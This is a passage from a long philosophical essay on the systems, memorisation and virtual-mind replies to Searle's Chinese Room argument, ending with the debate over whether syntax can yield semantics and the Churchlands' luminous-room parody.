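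What the room produces in Chinese depends on the rules and the notes, and hardly at all on who is working there. If anything in the room understands Chinese, there is little reason to expect it to be the operator. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes the systems reply as the charge that the example makes people look at the wrong agent. Margaret Boden, a philosopher of cognitive science, explained in 1988 that this is easy to do because Searle puts a conscious person where a computer would have a processor, which isn't conscious. This invites readers to see everything from that person's point of view.

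### The cleaner and the company

Block distinguishes a positive and a negative claim in the systems reply. The positive claim is that the system understands Chinese. The negative claim is that Searle cannot infer that the system doesn't understand Chinese from the fact that the operator doesn't. People often conflate the two, but someone can accept the negative claim and still think that the room understands nothing.

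The philosopher Jack Copeland, in *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, defends only the negative claim. He reduces Searle's argument to a single step, which in paraphrase is this:

- **Premise:** However much the operator manipulates the symbols, this will not make *him* understand the Chinese messages.
- **Conclusion:** However much the operator manipulates the symbols, this will not make *the system* understand the Chinese messages.

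An argument is valid if its conclusion cannot be false when its premises are true. Copeland shows that this argument is invalid by giving another of the same form. Bill, a cleaner, has never sold any pyjamas to Korea. It does not follow that the company he works for has never sold any there, because other people in the company may have done so.

Copeland agrees with Searle that the systems reply assumes what it is supposed to prove. Declaring that the system understands only repeats the claim of strong AI. Copeland's own point is about whether Searle's conclusion follows from his premises, and it doesn't depend on whether the system understands. In fact, he thinks Searle's conclusion is true of SAM, the Yale program.

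The narrow argument has the same gap, since one of its premises is about a system and the other is about a person. A computer, in the ordinary sense, includes its memory and the program stored there, so in Searle's story it corresponds to the operator together with the rulebook and the paper. The operator alone would be a counterexample to strong AI if strong AI were the view that whoever carries out the steps comes to understand.

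Damper objects to the company example. In a later version of it, the question is whether an organisation has taxable assets in Japan. He argues that a company can own things only because the law has created it to stand in for an individual, and that nothing like this is true of the room. He also doubts that Copeland has found anything new. If the systems reply is only that the system *could* understand, it already includes Copeland's point.

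Damper is right that a cautious version of the systems reply is hard to tell apart from Copeland's. The name matters little, as long as nobody takes the reply to claim that the room understands. Damper's own example of a question that no phrase book could handle answers his complaint about company law. When someone outside asks in Chinese what she asked just before the last question, the operator has no idea, and he has probably forgotten what the characters looked like too. The room still gives the right answer, because the earlier question is in the notes. So the room can do something that the operator cannot do on his own, and it can do so without any law giving it that ability, though this doesn't prove that the room understands her.

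Copeland finds the fallacy even plainer in the Chinese gym, a later variant of Searle's argument. A hall full of people who speak only English act out the workings of a neural network, a web of simple units that switch one another on and off. Searle says that no one in the gym speaks a word of Chinese, and that the system as a whole has no way to learn what any Chinese word means. Because each person does so little, few readers would expect one person's understanding to show what the whole gym understands. The step from part to whole is easier to overlook in the original room, where a single operator does all the work.

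### Is it a category mistake?

Boden put the objection more strongly, accusing Searle of a category mistake. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle made that phrase famous, and his example was a visitor who sees the colleges, libraries and laboratories of Oxford and then asks where the university is. Boden thinks that people, rather than their brains, see bean sprouts and understand English, although they couldn't do so without brains. In the passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, she accuses Searle of treating the brain as the "bearer" of intelligence when it is only the "causal basis". She was writing about a version of the story in which Searle sits inside a robot and does the work of its brain, but the point applies equally to the room.

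Dennett made the same charge in 1982, in an exchange of letters with Searle in The New York Review of Books. Dennett had said that *he* understands English and his brain doesn't. Searle retorted that one might as well insist that "I digest pizza; my stomach and my digestive tract don't". Dennett replied that a stomach may digest a pizza but doesn't eat one, and that nobody looks for the part of a person that enjoys it.

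This exchange shows that some verbs apply to parts of a person and others only to the whole, but it doesn't show which kind "understand" is. Searle saw nothing odd in saying that his brain understands English, and many neuroscientists talk the same way. It also makes sense to ask whether the operator understands Chinese, because he is a person and people can understand languages. He doesn't understand Chinese. If Searle makes a mistake, it is in concluding from this that nothing the operator helps to run understands Chinese either.

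Boden's principle also makes it harder to defend the claim that something other than the man understands Chinese. If understanding belongs to people, or at least to agents of some sort, then anyone who makes that claim has to explain how a man, a library and a box of pencils could make up an agent who speaks Chinese. Calling them a system isn't enough, because a man with a filing cabinet is a system too.

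### What the operator is in a position to know

Zinbiel thinks the operator is a very poor witness to whether the whole room understands Chinese, even though he is inside it and handles every symbol. Some people who accept that the question is about the whole room still put it to him. To show why he is a poor witness, Zinbiel redesigns the room with two slots. Messages in the Chinese slot go through the rulebook as before, while the operator reads the messages in the English slot and answers them himself.

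Suppose the room has just had a long discussion in Chinese about a story involving burgers. Somebody posts a question in the English slot: "Do you know what we've been discussing?" The operator replies that he suspected this was some sort of language algorithm, and guesses that the language is Chinese. The same question, posted in Chinese in the Chinese slot, gets the reply "Of course I know", in Chinese. Zinbiel asks what caused each answer. The English one came entirely from the operator's own brain, while the Chinese one depended on the rulebook at every step.

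Searle's original story has no such English slot for questions about what the Chinese conversation meant, but Zinbiel argues that readers use one anyway. They imagine being the operator, ask themselves in English whether they would understand, and conclude that they wouldn't. All the thinking behind this verdict happens in a human head that has never absorbed the rulebook.

Zinbiel then supposes that the operator has brain damage. He can still follow a written rule, but he forgets each one as soon as he moves on to the next. The room converses as well as ever, and nobody would ask this man what the room understands. Zinbiel argues that an ordinary operator differs from him only in degree, because no human can keep billions of numbers in mind and see how they are related. The room's understanding, if it has any, can't depend on how good the operator's memory is.

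According to Zinbiel, the usual systems reply does not address this problem, because people may agree to judge the whole system but still judge it from the operator's point of view. This seems right, and it helps explain why the reply has persuaded so few of Searle's supporters.

The operator's ignorance doesn't show whether the room understands anything, because he is in no position to know. As Copeland points out, we can't rely on what the room says either, because the dispute is about whether it means anything by its words. A rulebook with only one rule could have an operator give everyone the Chinese for "Of course I know".

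### A person and some bits of paper

Searle was somewhat embarrassed to answer the systems reply, because he thought it absurd that a person and some "bits of paper" might together understand Chinese. He found it hard to imagine how anyone not in the grip of an ideology could believe this.

Dennett thought that Searle's argument relied too heavily on the phrase "bits of paper". He suggested that Searle try "the Library of Congress with its attendant staff" instead, and see whether it still seemed so obvious that the whole could have no powers beyond those of its parts. Dennett and Hofstadter had misquoted the phrase five times as "a few slips of paper", and Searle protested that he had meant the opposite, because the program would take up a very large number of bits of paper. But he told Dennett that no amount of paper adds anything to the powers of the man's brain.

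That is true, but Dennett never denied it. He was talking about what the man and the paper can do together. Someone with a pencil and paper can multiply two twenty-digit numbers, which hardly anybody can do in their head, even though the paper hasn't improved their brain. To rule out understanding in the whole system, Searle would need to add that understanding Chinese depends entirely on the brain of whoever does the work. Computationalists reject that assumption, so Searle can't use it as a premise against them.

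Searle's sense that the idea is absurd may still count for something. Many people share it, and a theory with strange conclusions ought to have good evidence. But this is a direct judgement about a collection of equipment, much like the one Leibniz asked visitors to his mill to make. Searle put a person in the room to avoid relying on such a judgement. If the argument depends on how absurd it sounds to say that the person and the books together understand Chinese, the person's own ignorance of Chinese adds very little to it.

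### Who is begging the question?

Searle complained that the systems reply "simply begs the question", because its supporters gave no argument that the system understands. As far as he could see, the only reason to think so was that the room has a suitable program and can pass the Turing test. He had devised the example to question whether that is enough for understanding.

This complaint is fair against the positive claim, as even critics of Searle such as Copeland accept. It doesn't apply to the negative claim, because someone can point out a gap in an argument without insisting that the system understands anything.

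Searle also said that two systems could both pass the Turing test even though only one of them understands. In the original room, these would be the man reading English and the man using the rules and paper to respond in Chinese. Searle has to show that there is no understanding in the second case, since neither he nor his opponents can assume the answer.

The same difficulty affects the English questions, which served as a control in the original story. They work well as a control for conclusions about the man but poorly for conclusions about the system, because he answers the English questions by himself and the Chinese ones with an enormous rulebook.

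### Stomachs and thermostats

Searle next argued that the systems reply would count far too many things as mental. If having an input, an output and a program in between is enough for understanding, he said, it is hard to see how to exclude the stomach. At some level of description the stomach processes information and implements any number of programs, as do the heart and the liver. Searle rejected the objection that the room takes in information while the stomach takes in only food. He replied that, from the operator's point of view, there is no information in the Chinese either. The information exists only for the programmers and the people outside, who could also treat the contents of a stomach as information if they wanted.

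This is a good argument against anyone who thinks that any program is enough for understanding. But defenders of the systems reply were talking about a program that can hold a conversation in Chinese, and there is no reason to think that a stomach implements one. Suppose someone claims to have found the answer "No, he didn't eat the hamburger" in the movements of his stomach last night. He needs a code that turns the movements into Chinese, and he has to work out the answer before he can devise the code. He then needs a new code for the next question. The room's replies, however, are in ordinary Chinese, so a Chinese speaker can read all of them without ever having seen the rulebook.

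Searle's remark about the operator's point of view doesn't close this gap. It is true that the operator finds no information in the symbols, but his ignorance settles nothing about the system he is part of. (Whether symbols can have a meaning that doesn't depend on anyone's reading them is a harder question, and it arises for all computers.)

The thermostat example comes from John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, who wrote in 1979 that "machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs". Searle replied that real beliefs can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic, rational or superstitious, and he thought it plain that a thermostat has nothing of the kind. He held, explicitly without arguing for it, that the study of the mind starts from facts such as that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that denies these facts is false. He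 also thought that McCarthy's view would be fatal to strong AI, because if minds are everywhere, a theory of the mind can no longer explain what makes minds different from livers.

The argument may work against McCarthy, although in the sentence Searle quotes, McCarthy also refers to machines that solve problems, and it was Searle who added the telephone and the light switch. It doesn't refute the systems reply, because someone can hold that the room understands Chinese and that thermostats believe nothing. Searle's own list of the varieties of belief helps to distinguish the room from a thermostat. A thermostat can do little more than turn the heating on and off, whereas the room answers as well as a native speaker, so it could at least appear hesitant on one subject and dogmatic on another.

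Searle was nonetheless right to ask for a principle. Anyone who says that some systems understand because of the programs they run should be able to say which programs produce understanding, and why. Answering that they are the ones that pass the Turing test would raise again Searle's complaint about begging the question.

### Levels without meaning

Searle gave a better answer in the exchange of 1982. Dennett had accused him of denying that the whole system understands on the grounds that no part of it does. Searle replied that this "is not and has never been my argument". He accepted that a system can have properties that its parts lack. Water is liquid although no single molecule is, and he thought consciousness was a higher-level feature of the brain in much the same way. But he considered the distinction between levels irrelevant here, because neither the man nor the system has "any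 way of attaching any meanings to the Chinese symbols". He added that no supporter of the systems reply had even begun to show how a system could do so, even one as big as the Library of Congress.

This is a reasonable demand. We accept that a traffic jam moves backwards because we can see how the cars make it do so, and physicists can explain how molecules make a liquid. Nobody in 1982 could give a comparable account of how following rules about shapes would produce an understanding of hamburgers, and mentioning levels doesn't provide one.

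But this answer changes the argument, because Searle no longer infers anything about the system from the operator's ignorance. He relies instead on the premise that syntax is not sufficient for semantics, and applies it directly to the system. That premise may be true, and if it is, it would count against the room even if nobody were inside. But Searle can't use the story of the operator to support the premise, because the story is evidence only about the operator.

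### The burden of proof

Searle offered the room as a refutation of strong AI, which is a claim about whatever system runs the program. His counterexample therefore has to be a whole system that runs the program without understanding. So far he has described only a system with one part that doesn't understand. A critic can answer him by showing that he hasn't ruled out understanding in the whole system, without having to prove that the system understands.

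Shaffer (2009), in *A Logical Hole in the Chinese Room*, objects to the unstated premise that if the person in the room lacks the mental states of a Chinese speaker, then syntax is not sufficient for mental content. Searle needs this premise to get from his story to his general conclusion. Shaffer agrees that critics usually beg the question when they reply that the room understands Chinese, or that the operator does after all. He thinks he need only describe a possible world in which the premise is false. His world is just like ours except that, by a law of nature, meaning emerges from any sufficiently rich system of syntax. Searle's story does not rule out such a world, and Shaffer adds that it may be the one we live in. To save the argument, Searle would have to prove that meaning could not emerge this way in any possible world.

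Shaffer's example achieves only part of what he wants. If meaning arises in his world because of a special law of nature, Searle can say that the program isn't sufficient *by itself*. So the example doesn't support a version of strong AI on which the right program would produce understanding whatever the laws of nature were. But it does count against Searle's further claim that actual computers understand nothing, because the story of the room doesn't rule out that the laws of our own world might be such that a machine running the right program understands Chinese.

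Even without showing that such a world is really possible, critics can ask what supports the unstated premise. If the support is that syntax never amounts to meaning, Searle has assumed his conclusion.

A critic who claims that the room, or some actual computer, does understand Chinese needs separate evidence for that claim, because the failure of Searle's inference is not evidence for it.

Searle's best chance of meeting his own burden of proof was to close the gap between the operator and the system. In his main reply to the systems theorists, he therefore had the operator memorize the entire rulebook. He thought that if nothing in the system lay outside the person, there would be nothing else to do the understanding.

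## What changes if the person memorises the whole program?

Memorising the program removes the rulebook and the paper, so nobody can still say that the man and his books understand Chinese together. To conclude that nothing understands Chinese, Searle must also assume that if a person can't do something, no part of him can do it either. His critics reply that running the program might create a second mind in the man's head, which understands Chinese without the man knowing it exists.

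### The operator goes outdoors

Searle asks us to imagine that the operator memorises all the rules and banks of Chinese symbols. He does every calculation in his head, so he can leave the room and work outdoors. He still doesn't know what the symbols mean. In a passage that Copeland quotes, Searle says the system doesn't know either, "because there isn't anything in the system that isn't in him".

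The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this move with a later thought experiment, which the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers described in 1998. A man called Otto is losing his memory and writes what he needs to know in a notebook. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook can do the job of the memory he has lost. Searle in effect reverses the process by moving the contents of the books into the man's head. He argues that if the man understood Chinese with the books, he should understand it just as well after memorising them. Searle says the man still wouldn't understand it, and concludes that there was no understanding in the room to begin with.

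Nobody could memorise a whole program of this kind. Just reading through the numbers in a language model with 70 billion parameters, at one a second, would take more than 2,200 years, and the operator would have to remember them all. This doesn't defeat the argument, any more than the slowness of the original room does, but it affects how far we can trust our judgement of the case. The man in the original room was an ordinary person with a dull job. Damper reports that Douglas Hofstadter complained in 1980 that anyone who could do all this from memory would not be human, yet Searle invites readers to identify with him as if he were. Searle can fairly insist that the man would tell us, in English, that he didn't know what he had been saying in Chinese, but it is less clear that nothing else in such an enormous memory could know.

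Ned Block points out that the system still has its other components after the person memorises the program. In an exchange that Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi compiled from Block's and Searle's writings, he observes that an operator who used to copy a symbol from one sheet of scratch paper to another must now copy it from one mental note to another. The operator still does the processor's job and now does the memory's as well. The components are harder to see inside his head, but applying a rule is still different from the rule itself and from the notes it operates on.

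### If he can't do it, can part of him?

Copeland shows what Searle now needs in order to reach his conclusion. Slightly reworded, the new argument is:

1. The operator does not understand Chinese.
2. The system is part of the operator.
3. If a person cannot do something, no part of that person can do it.
4. Therefore the system does not understand Chinese.

This argument is valid, unlike the original one. In the original, Searle argued from a part (the man) to the whole (the system). Once the man has memorised the program, the system is part of him, so Searle argues from the whole to the part, which depends on premise 3. Copeland calls this premise the "Part-Of" principle and notes that Searle never says why he believes it.

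It is false that if a person can't do something, no part of him can. A man can't fit through a letterbox, although his hand can. Copeland gives a counterexample closer to thinking. He imagines AI researchers who wire a man's brain to a computer screen and imprint a program on a small area of his cortex, without damaging any of his other abilities. The program proves theorems of tense logic, the logic of statements about past and future. The man can't make sense of the formulas on the screen, but part of him is proving them.

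Copeland's later version, from 2002, doesn't involve kidnapping. He says that parts of our brains solve tensor equations, a kind of mathematics most people have never encountered, and that this is how we catch cricket balls. Whether a fielder's brain solves any equations is debatable, since he can also get to the ball by running so that it seems to rise at a steady rate. The kidnapping story doesn't depend on how fielders do it. Damper finds that story wildly implausible, but a counterexample to a general principle only has to be possible. The story is also no more far-fetched than a man who has memorised a program for speaking Chinese.

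Searle might say that the victim can now prove theorems of tense logic, because part of him can. Copeland replies that the victim's denial that he can prove them would then be worthless as evidence. So would the operator's denial that he understands Chinese, which Searle relies on.

A better reply is that the patch of cortex produces proofs without understanding them, as a pocket calculator produces sums. Searle could then restrict his principle to the claim that if a person doesn't understand something, no part of him does. Copeland answers with an even stranger case, in which the researchers get the victim's liver to work like a brain. This case is especially awkward for Searle because he believes that anything with the right causal powers would have a mind, whatever it was made of. If the liver acquired those powers, it could understand things its owner didn't.

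Searle could still say that such a liver would have become a separate creature and would no longer be part of the man. But then he would need to defend premise 2. Late in pregnancy, a deaf woman's unborn child can hear music that she can't, even though the child is entirely inside her. If the child is part of her, then a part can hear what the whole cannot. If it isn't, then being inside someone isn't enough to make a thing part of them, and Searle's story establishes only that the system is inside the operator.

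### Jekyll and Hyde

In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1980) called the person who follows the program Mr Hyde and the process he carries out in his head Dr Jekyll. Everyone agrees that Hyde understands no Chinese, but McCarthy contended that Jekyll does, as long as the process meets certain other conditions for understanding. In Stevenson's novel the two characters take turns controlling one body, whereas in Searle's story Hyde produces Jekyll by following a program that specifies him.

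This is an early form of the virtual mind reply. The systems reply credits understanding to the whole system, but the virtual mind reply credits it to something that the running system creates. Step by step, it goes like this:

1. The operator doesn't understand Chinese, whether he is in the room or outdoors.
2. What matters for AI is whether running the program creates understanding, not whether the thing that runs it is the thing that understands.
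3. A running program can create agents with characteristics of their own. One games console can run a clever character who speaks only Chinese and a stupid one who speaks only English, and the console is not identical with either.
4. If running the Chinese program creates a mind, that mind could be distinct from the operator and from the physical system.
5. So the operator's ignorance of Chinese doesn't show that the program has created no mind that understands it.

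Several people who commented on Searle's article in 1980 suggested that one body could hold more than one mind. Marvin Minsky, another founder of artificial intelligence, thought philosophers were wrong to suppose that each mind contains a single believer. If a mind were split so that one part only did the routine work of running the other, he expected each part to have its own experience, perhaps on a different time scale, and he wasn't surprised that the person running the program knew no Chinese. Dennett suggested that the person who had memorised the program might be two people in one body, or an English speaker engulfed by a Chinese speaker.

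Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher pointed out that Searle's answer assumes no other mind could depend on his mental processes without his knowing. They thought that if he faithfully carried out a sufficiently elaborate program, mental processes could occur that he was unaware of. The other mind, which they called the "passenger", might even learn about Searle from his behaviour and from what other people said about him, while Searle learned nothing about it.

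### Brothers and sisters

Suppose the man who has memorised the program is an only child from Ohio. A woman asks him in English whether he has any brothers or sisters, and he says no. When she asks again in Chinese, he doesn't recognise the question, so he works through the rules and produces the sounds they call for. The sounds mean that he has an elder sister in Chengdu who has just had a baby. The woman congratulates him in English, and he has no idea what she is talking about. She asks in Chinese how the baby is sleeping, and his reply means that it sleeps badly and its mother is exhausted.

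The two answers have different causes. The operator says in English that he is an only child because he remembers growing up alone. The Chinese answer about a sister in Chengdu comes entirely from the program and its data. If a woman from Glasgow with six brothers had memorised the same program, she would have given a different answer in English but the same one in Chinese.

In the 1990s, David Cole argued that *if* running the program creates someone who understands Chinese, that person is not the operator. The Yale programs answered questions in the third person about what happened in restaurants, so it hardly mattered whose answers they were. But a program that can pass for a native speaker must also deal with questions such as "How tall are you?" and "What is your attitude toward Mao?", and the operator's height and politics have no influence on the replies.

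Cole also imagined a program that converses in both Chinese and Korean. The answers in the two languages reflect different memories and opinions, and whoever answers in Chinese denies knowing any Korean. One mind can't know Korean and not know it. So if there are minds behind the answers, there are two, and the operator can't be identical with both. Since he contributes to both in the same way, there is no reason to identify him with either. Cole thinks the same reasoning applies to the physical system, and that minds are more abstract than the things that realise them.

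Cole's argument shows who would understand Chinese if anyone did, but not that anyone does. The sister in Chengdu doesn't exist, and the person who talks about her may not either. A novelist can give two characters incompatible memories without creating two minds. The comparison is imperfect, since a novelist understands what her characters say and the operator doesn't. Schank suggested in 1980 that the person who wrote the rules is the one who understands. That seems right for SAM, whose authors wrote the restaurant script themselves. It is harder to believe of a program that can discuss anything, because it would often give answers its authors had never thought of, in conversations they had never heard.

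### Implementing a mind and having one

The philosopher John Haugeland argued in 2002 that Searle had asked the wrong question. Searle asks what it would be like to consciously carry out, in his own mind, the operations that are supposed to implement another mind. According to Haugeland, we should expect Searle not to understand Chinese, because he is only the implementer. This is the same mistake about levels of description as before, although both levels are now inside one person's head.

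Chalmers made a similar point in 1996. He described the operator as a kind of demon who merely makes sure that each symbol has its proper effect on the next, and whose own consciousness has no bearing on what the system as a whole is like. He thought we might regard the case as "two mental systems realized within the same physical space". The operator's experiences arise from one kind of organisation, and the Chinese speaker's would arise from a quite different kind.

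Block imagines that the operator has a nine-to-five job doing what the memorised program dictates. If someone speaks to him in English during working hours, he asks them, in Chinese, to speak Chinese. When he stops at five o'clock, Chinese is gibberish to him. Block thinks that if the systems reply is right, two intelligent systems share this man's body, and he is not aware of the thoughts of one of them.

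Maudlin thought that Searle had no adequate answer to the virtual mind reply. In *Computation and Consciousness* (1989), which is mainly about the claim that a machine could be conscious because of the program it runs, he says Searle "has done nothing to discount the possibility of simultaneously existing disjoint mentalities" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), meaning separate minds that exist in the same place at once.

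### What the Chinese subsystem knows

Searle considered the suggestion that the operator contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. He replied that the two are "not even remotely alike", because the English subsystem knows that the stories are about restaurants and what the word "hamburgers" stands for, while the Chinese subsystem knows only which squiggle comes after which. He added that the Chinese subsystem is really just the part of the English subsystem that shuffles meaningless symbols according to rules in English.

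This accurately describes what the operator knows while he works, but the critics were asking about the Chinese speaker he might be implementing. The computer scientist Robert Wilensky thought Searle had reversed what the two speakers would know. In his view, the English speaker is conscious of moving symbols about but has no idea what larger task he is engaged in. A Chinese speaker, if one exists, would be engaged in the larger task and know nothing about the symbols, just as people who chat about hamburgers know nothing about their own neurons.

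The rules are in English, and the operator follows them with the English-speaking part of his mind, but this doesn't help Searle either. One program can run on top of another without the two sharing abilities. Someone could use a word processor to write out everything a chess program does, one move at a time, but that wouldn't make playing chess one of the word processor's abilities.

Searle has a point about the contrast between the two subsystems. The operator's English is connected to everything else in his life. If someone tells him in English that his house is on fire, he runs home, but if someone tells him in Chinese, he produces a suitably alarmed reply and stays where he is. Sloman and Croucher used this example, and they agreed with Searle that the process he described was not understanding. They thought it lacked the right links to beliefs, motives and decisions, but that a larger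 program could supply them. Their position therefore supports Searle's opponents less than it first appears to, because it allows for an unnoticed mind but does not imply that every program that talks well would produce one.

### A mind that nobody has noticed

Harnad regards the memorised version as decisive. He dismisses the idea of a second mind as a conjecture made up to save a theory in trouble, and says that similar speculations could save even creationism. He admits that they show Searle's argument isn't a proof, but maintains that it is still "the only plausible prediction based on what we know". Nothing in psychology suggests that learning many meaningless symbols would give anyone a second personality that speaks Chinese.

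Harnad's confidence rests on what he calls "Searle's Periscope". Normally we can't become another being to find out whether it has a mind. But if mental states are just computational states, a person can get into the same state as a computer by running its program, and then check whether this produces understanding. In the thought experiment, Searle does this and finds that he still doesn't understand Chinese.

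The periscope works only if any understanding would belong to the operator himself. If it belonged to another system that his brain was running, he could fail to find it in himself even though it existed. The second mind is also somewhat less ad hoc than Harnad suggests. Computationalists already held that running the right program produces a mind, whatever runs it, so they could have predicted a second mind in the operator before Searle raised the case. But they have no independent evidence that the prediction is true.

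Cole and Block both compare the operator to someone with multiple personalities, one of which may be unaware of another. If such cases are genuine, they show that someone can share a head with another mind without knowing it, but not that a memorised program could produce that other mind. Searle already accepts that human brains produce minds, so he could accept that a brain might sometimes produce two.

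In a 2002 article, the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose found it very implausible that carrying out an algorithm should produce "some kind of disembodied 'understanding'" that doesn't affect the person's own consciousness. He was imagining a crowd as large as the population of India doing the processing. Penrose already believed that computation cannot account for consciousness, partly because of Gödel's theorems about the limits of formal systems. "Disembodied" is an unfair word for the version in which one man memorises the program, because the second mind would depend on the same brain as the first. But Penrose is right that the idea is hard to believe. A brain does plenty without affecting its owner's consciousness, such as controlling the heartbeat, but we don't usually suppose that any of these processes has opinions of its own.

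Christian Kaernbach tried to settle the matter by experiment. His participants learned the rules of a finite field, a number system with a limited set of numbers in which adding or multiplying any two gives another number in the set. On a dial with the five numbers 0 to 4, for example, 3 plus 4 is 2. Kaernbach replaced the numbers with letters, so participants saw only letters and rules for combining them. They started with a table of the rules and eventually memorised them, like the person who memorises the program.

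The participants mastered the rules but reported no knowledge of what the letters stood for. To look for hidden knowledge, Kaernbach compared their reaction times with those of a control group who had been told what the letters meant. The two groups showed strikingly similar patterns, which he traced to the load on memory and to the way one response prepares people for the next. Both effects depend only on the form of the task, not on any grasp of the arithmetic. He found no trace of hidden understanding, and reported in 2005 that the result went against the virtual mind reply.

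The experiment supports Searle's claim about the operator, which his critics had mostly conceded. It provides little evidence about a second mind, because Kaernbach looked for unspoken knowledge in the participants, and the virtual mind reply concerns a mind other than theirs. Also, no computationalist would expect a table of sums to produce a mind.

### Is it enough that a second mind is possible?

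Shaffer describes a possible world where a law of nature makes meaning emerge from rich enough syntax. He regards this as a stronger version of the systems reply. Critics who use it need only claim that syntax *could* be sufficient for semantics. Donald Nute replied in 2011 in "A Logical Hole the Chinese Room Avoids".

As with the original room, this does not defend a strict form of strong AI, which says that the right program produces understanding whatever the laws of nature are. It may even help Searle, because if meaning emerges only through an extra law, there is presumably a possible world without that law where the same program runs and nobody understands anything.

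Searle's account of his target fits the strict form. In his 1980 response to the commentaries, he said that strong AI takes intentionality to be nothing more than running the right program, rather than a by-product of running it. Shaffer concedes some of this when he says that strong AI may turn out to be less deflationary than it looked, that is, it may need a theory of how meaning emerges rather than simply equating meaning with handling symbols.

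Most people who ask whether a real machine understands want to know whether the program would produce understanding under the actual laws of nature. The memorised version doesn't settle this any more than the room did. It describes a man who runs the program and doesn't himself understand Chinese, but Searle needs a case in which *nothing* understands it. The mere possibility of a law like Shaffer's is also no reason to think that such a law exists.

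### What Searle gains

The memorised version is an effective reply to anyone who thinks the books and paper supply what the man lacks, as they do when he uses them to multiply twenty-digit numbers. If the understanding depended on the equipment being outside him, moving it into his head should make a difference, and it isn't clear why it would.

Memorising the program also forces defenders of strong AI to reword their claim. According to the narrow argument's first premise, whatever runs the right program comes to understand Chinese. The outdoor operator runs the program unaided and doesn't understand Chinese, so the premise is false if he counts as what runs it. Defenders can say instead that running the program brings about *something* that understands. This is just as bold, but it is different from the claim in the title of Schank's 1978 paper, that the computer itself understands.

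Anyone who holds that running the program creates a mind that understands Chinese has to accept that a man could share his head with a woman who believes she has a sister in Chengdu, and never find out. She would exist because he recites the rules to himself in the right order, and her thoughts would stop whenever he took a break. Many people will see this as a reason to reject the theory, and it is one, but it doesn't prove the theory false. The operator's testimony can't prove it either, because he would say the same thing whether or not she existed. Searle has to show that the symbols mean nothing to anyone except the Chinese speakers who hear them, and moving the symbols from paper to the operator's memory doesn't help him show that.

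## Can a running program have meaning as well as form?

Perhaps a running program can have meaning as well as form, and Searle's general argument doesn't show otherwise. That argument assumes that syntax is neither constitutive of semantics nor sufficient for it, which is to say that handling symbols by their shapes is not what meaning consists in and does not guarantee it. This is plainly true of formulas on paper. But when a computer runs a program, events in the machine cause other events, and it is much less obvious that those causes could never give its symbols a meaning.

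### One set of rules, two meanings

Logicians routinely separate form from meaning. They first list the symbols of a formal system and the rules for turning one string of symbols into another. Only afterwards do they say what the symbols stand for, if anything. A very small system might have two marks, A and B, and four rules for replacing two neighbouring marks with one:

- AA becomes A.
- AB becomes B.
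- BA becomes B.
- BB becomes A.

With these rules, BABB becomes BBB, then AB, then B. A child could work this out without knowing what the marks mean, and so far they don't mean anything. But suppose that A stands for an even number, B for an odd number, and writing them side by side for addition. The last rule then means that two odd numbers add up to an even one, which is true, and the other three rules are true as well. Suppose instead that A stands for a positive number, B for a negative number, and writing them side by side for multiplication. All four rules are true again, and nothing in the marks or the rules favours either reading.

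Searle makes the same point about the room. He imagines that the operator treats the Chinese symbols as chess moves, while a woman looking in through the window reads them as stock market predictions. Searle asks which of these meanings the system is "giving off". He thinks there is no limit to the possible interpretations, and that the symbols therefore have no meaning of their own.

He exaggerates a little, because rules limit how their symbols can be read. If A stood for odd numbers and B for even ones, the first rule would mean that two odd numbers add up to an odd number, which is false. Codebreakers depend on such limits. If a code always replaces each letter of an English message with the same other letter, a message of about 30 letters or more usually has only one sensible solution. But the message gets its meaning from the person who wrote it, so having only one solution doesn't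 show that the symbols mean anything to the system that handles them.

Computationalists are impressed that logic can supply rules that refer only to the shapes of symbols, yet are guaranteed never to lead from truths to a falsehood. A machine that responds only to shapes can therefore still use its symbols in ways that fit their meanings. Searle describes their hope as getting the rules of proof right and letting the semantics take care of itself. Such rules explain how a machine could reason well with symbols that already have meanings, but not how the symbols got those meanings.

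### What the definition leaves out

Searle wrote in 1990 that the premise about syntax is, at one level, "true by definition", because he uses "syntax" for elements that have no meaning of their own. But this definition creates a problem for his other premise, that programs are purely syntactic. Even if a program is defined only by shapes and rules, it doesn't follow that its symbols have only shape when a machine runs it. Similarly, a customer may have opinions even though his tailor's measurements don't include them.

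According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Georges Rey objected in 2002 that the symbols in a computation usually do have a meaning, although the definition of the computation doesn't mention it. Searle can reply that any such meaning comes from the people who write and use the program, as a road sign's meaning does. Searle may be right, but he can't establish this by definition alone.

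### The luminous room

Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, accuse Searle of assuming what he has to prove. The researchers he was attacking hoped that if symbols moved around inside a machine in the right pattern, with the right connections to its inputs and outputs, the machine would have the same mental states as a person. In his premise about syntax, Searle simply denies this. The Churchlands estimate that this premise already carries 90 per cent of the weight of his conclusion, so it can't persuade anyone who doubts the conclusion.

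To show what is wrong, they construct a parallel argument about light:

1. Electricity and magnetism are forces.
2. The essential property of light is luminance.
3. Forces by themselves are neither constitutive of luminance nor sufficient for it.
4. Therefore electricity and magnetism are neither constitutive of light nor sufficient for it.

They imagine a critic putting this forward soon after 1864, when the physicist James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves. To support the third line, the critic offers the example that Pinker later borrowed, in which a man pumps a magnet up and down in a dark room and the room stays pitch-black. But Maxwell was right. The man does make waves, though he pumps too slowly for anyone to see them, by a factor of about 10¹⁵. (At one stroke a second, each wave would be 300,000 kilometres long.)

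Maxwell couldn't have won this dispute by pointing at the room. The Churchlands think his only option was to deny the third line, say that the experiment showed nothing about the nature of light, and call for research into whether electromagnetic waves behave as light does. They recommend answering Searle the same way. They add that Goethe and William Blake found it inconceivable that small particles could make up light, and that people once couldn't imagine how lifeless matter could make up a living thing.

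Searle replied that the two cases are not alike. Physicists explain light by what electromagnetic radiation causes, but symbols, considered simply as symbols, have no physical powers except to cause the next step when the machine is running. He therefore sees no point in waiting for research into the causal properties of 0s and 1s. He grants that a computer's hardware has physical effects, such as heat and a humming noise, and that it is logically possible for it to produce consciousness too, though he thinks science rules this out. Even if it did, the hardware would be causing the consciousness, and according to strong AI the hardware doesn't matter.

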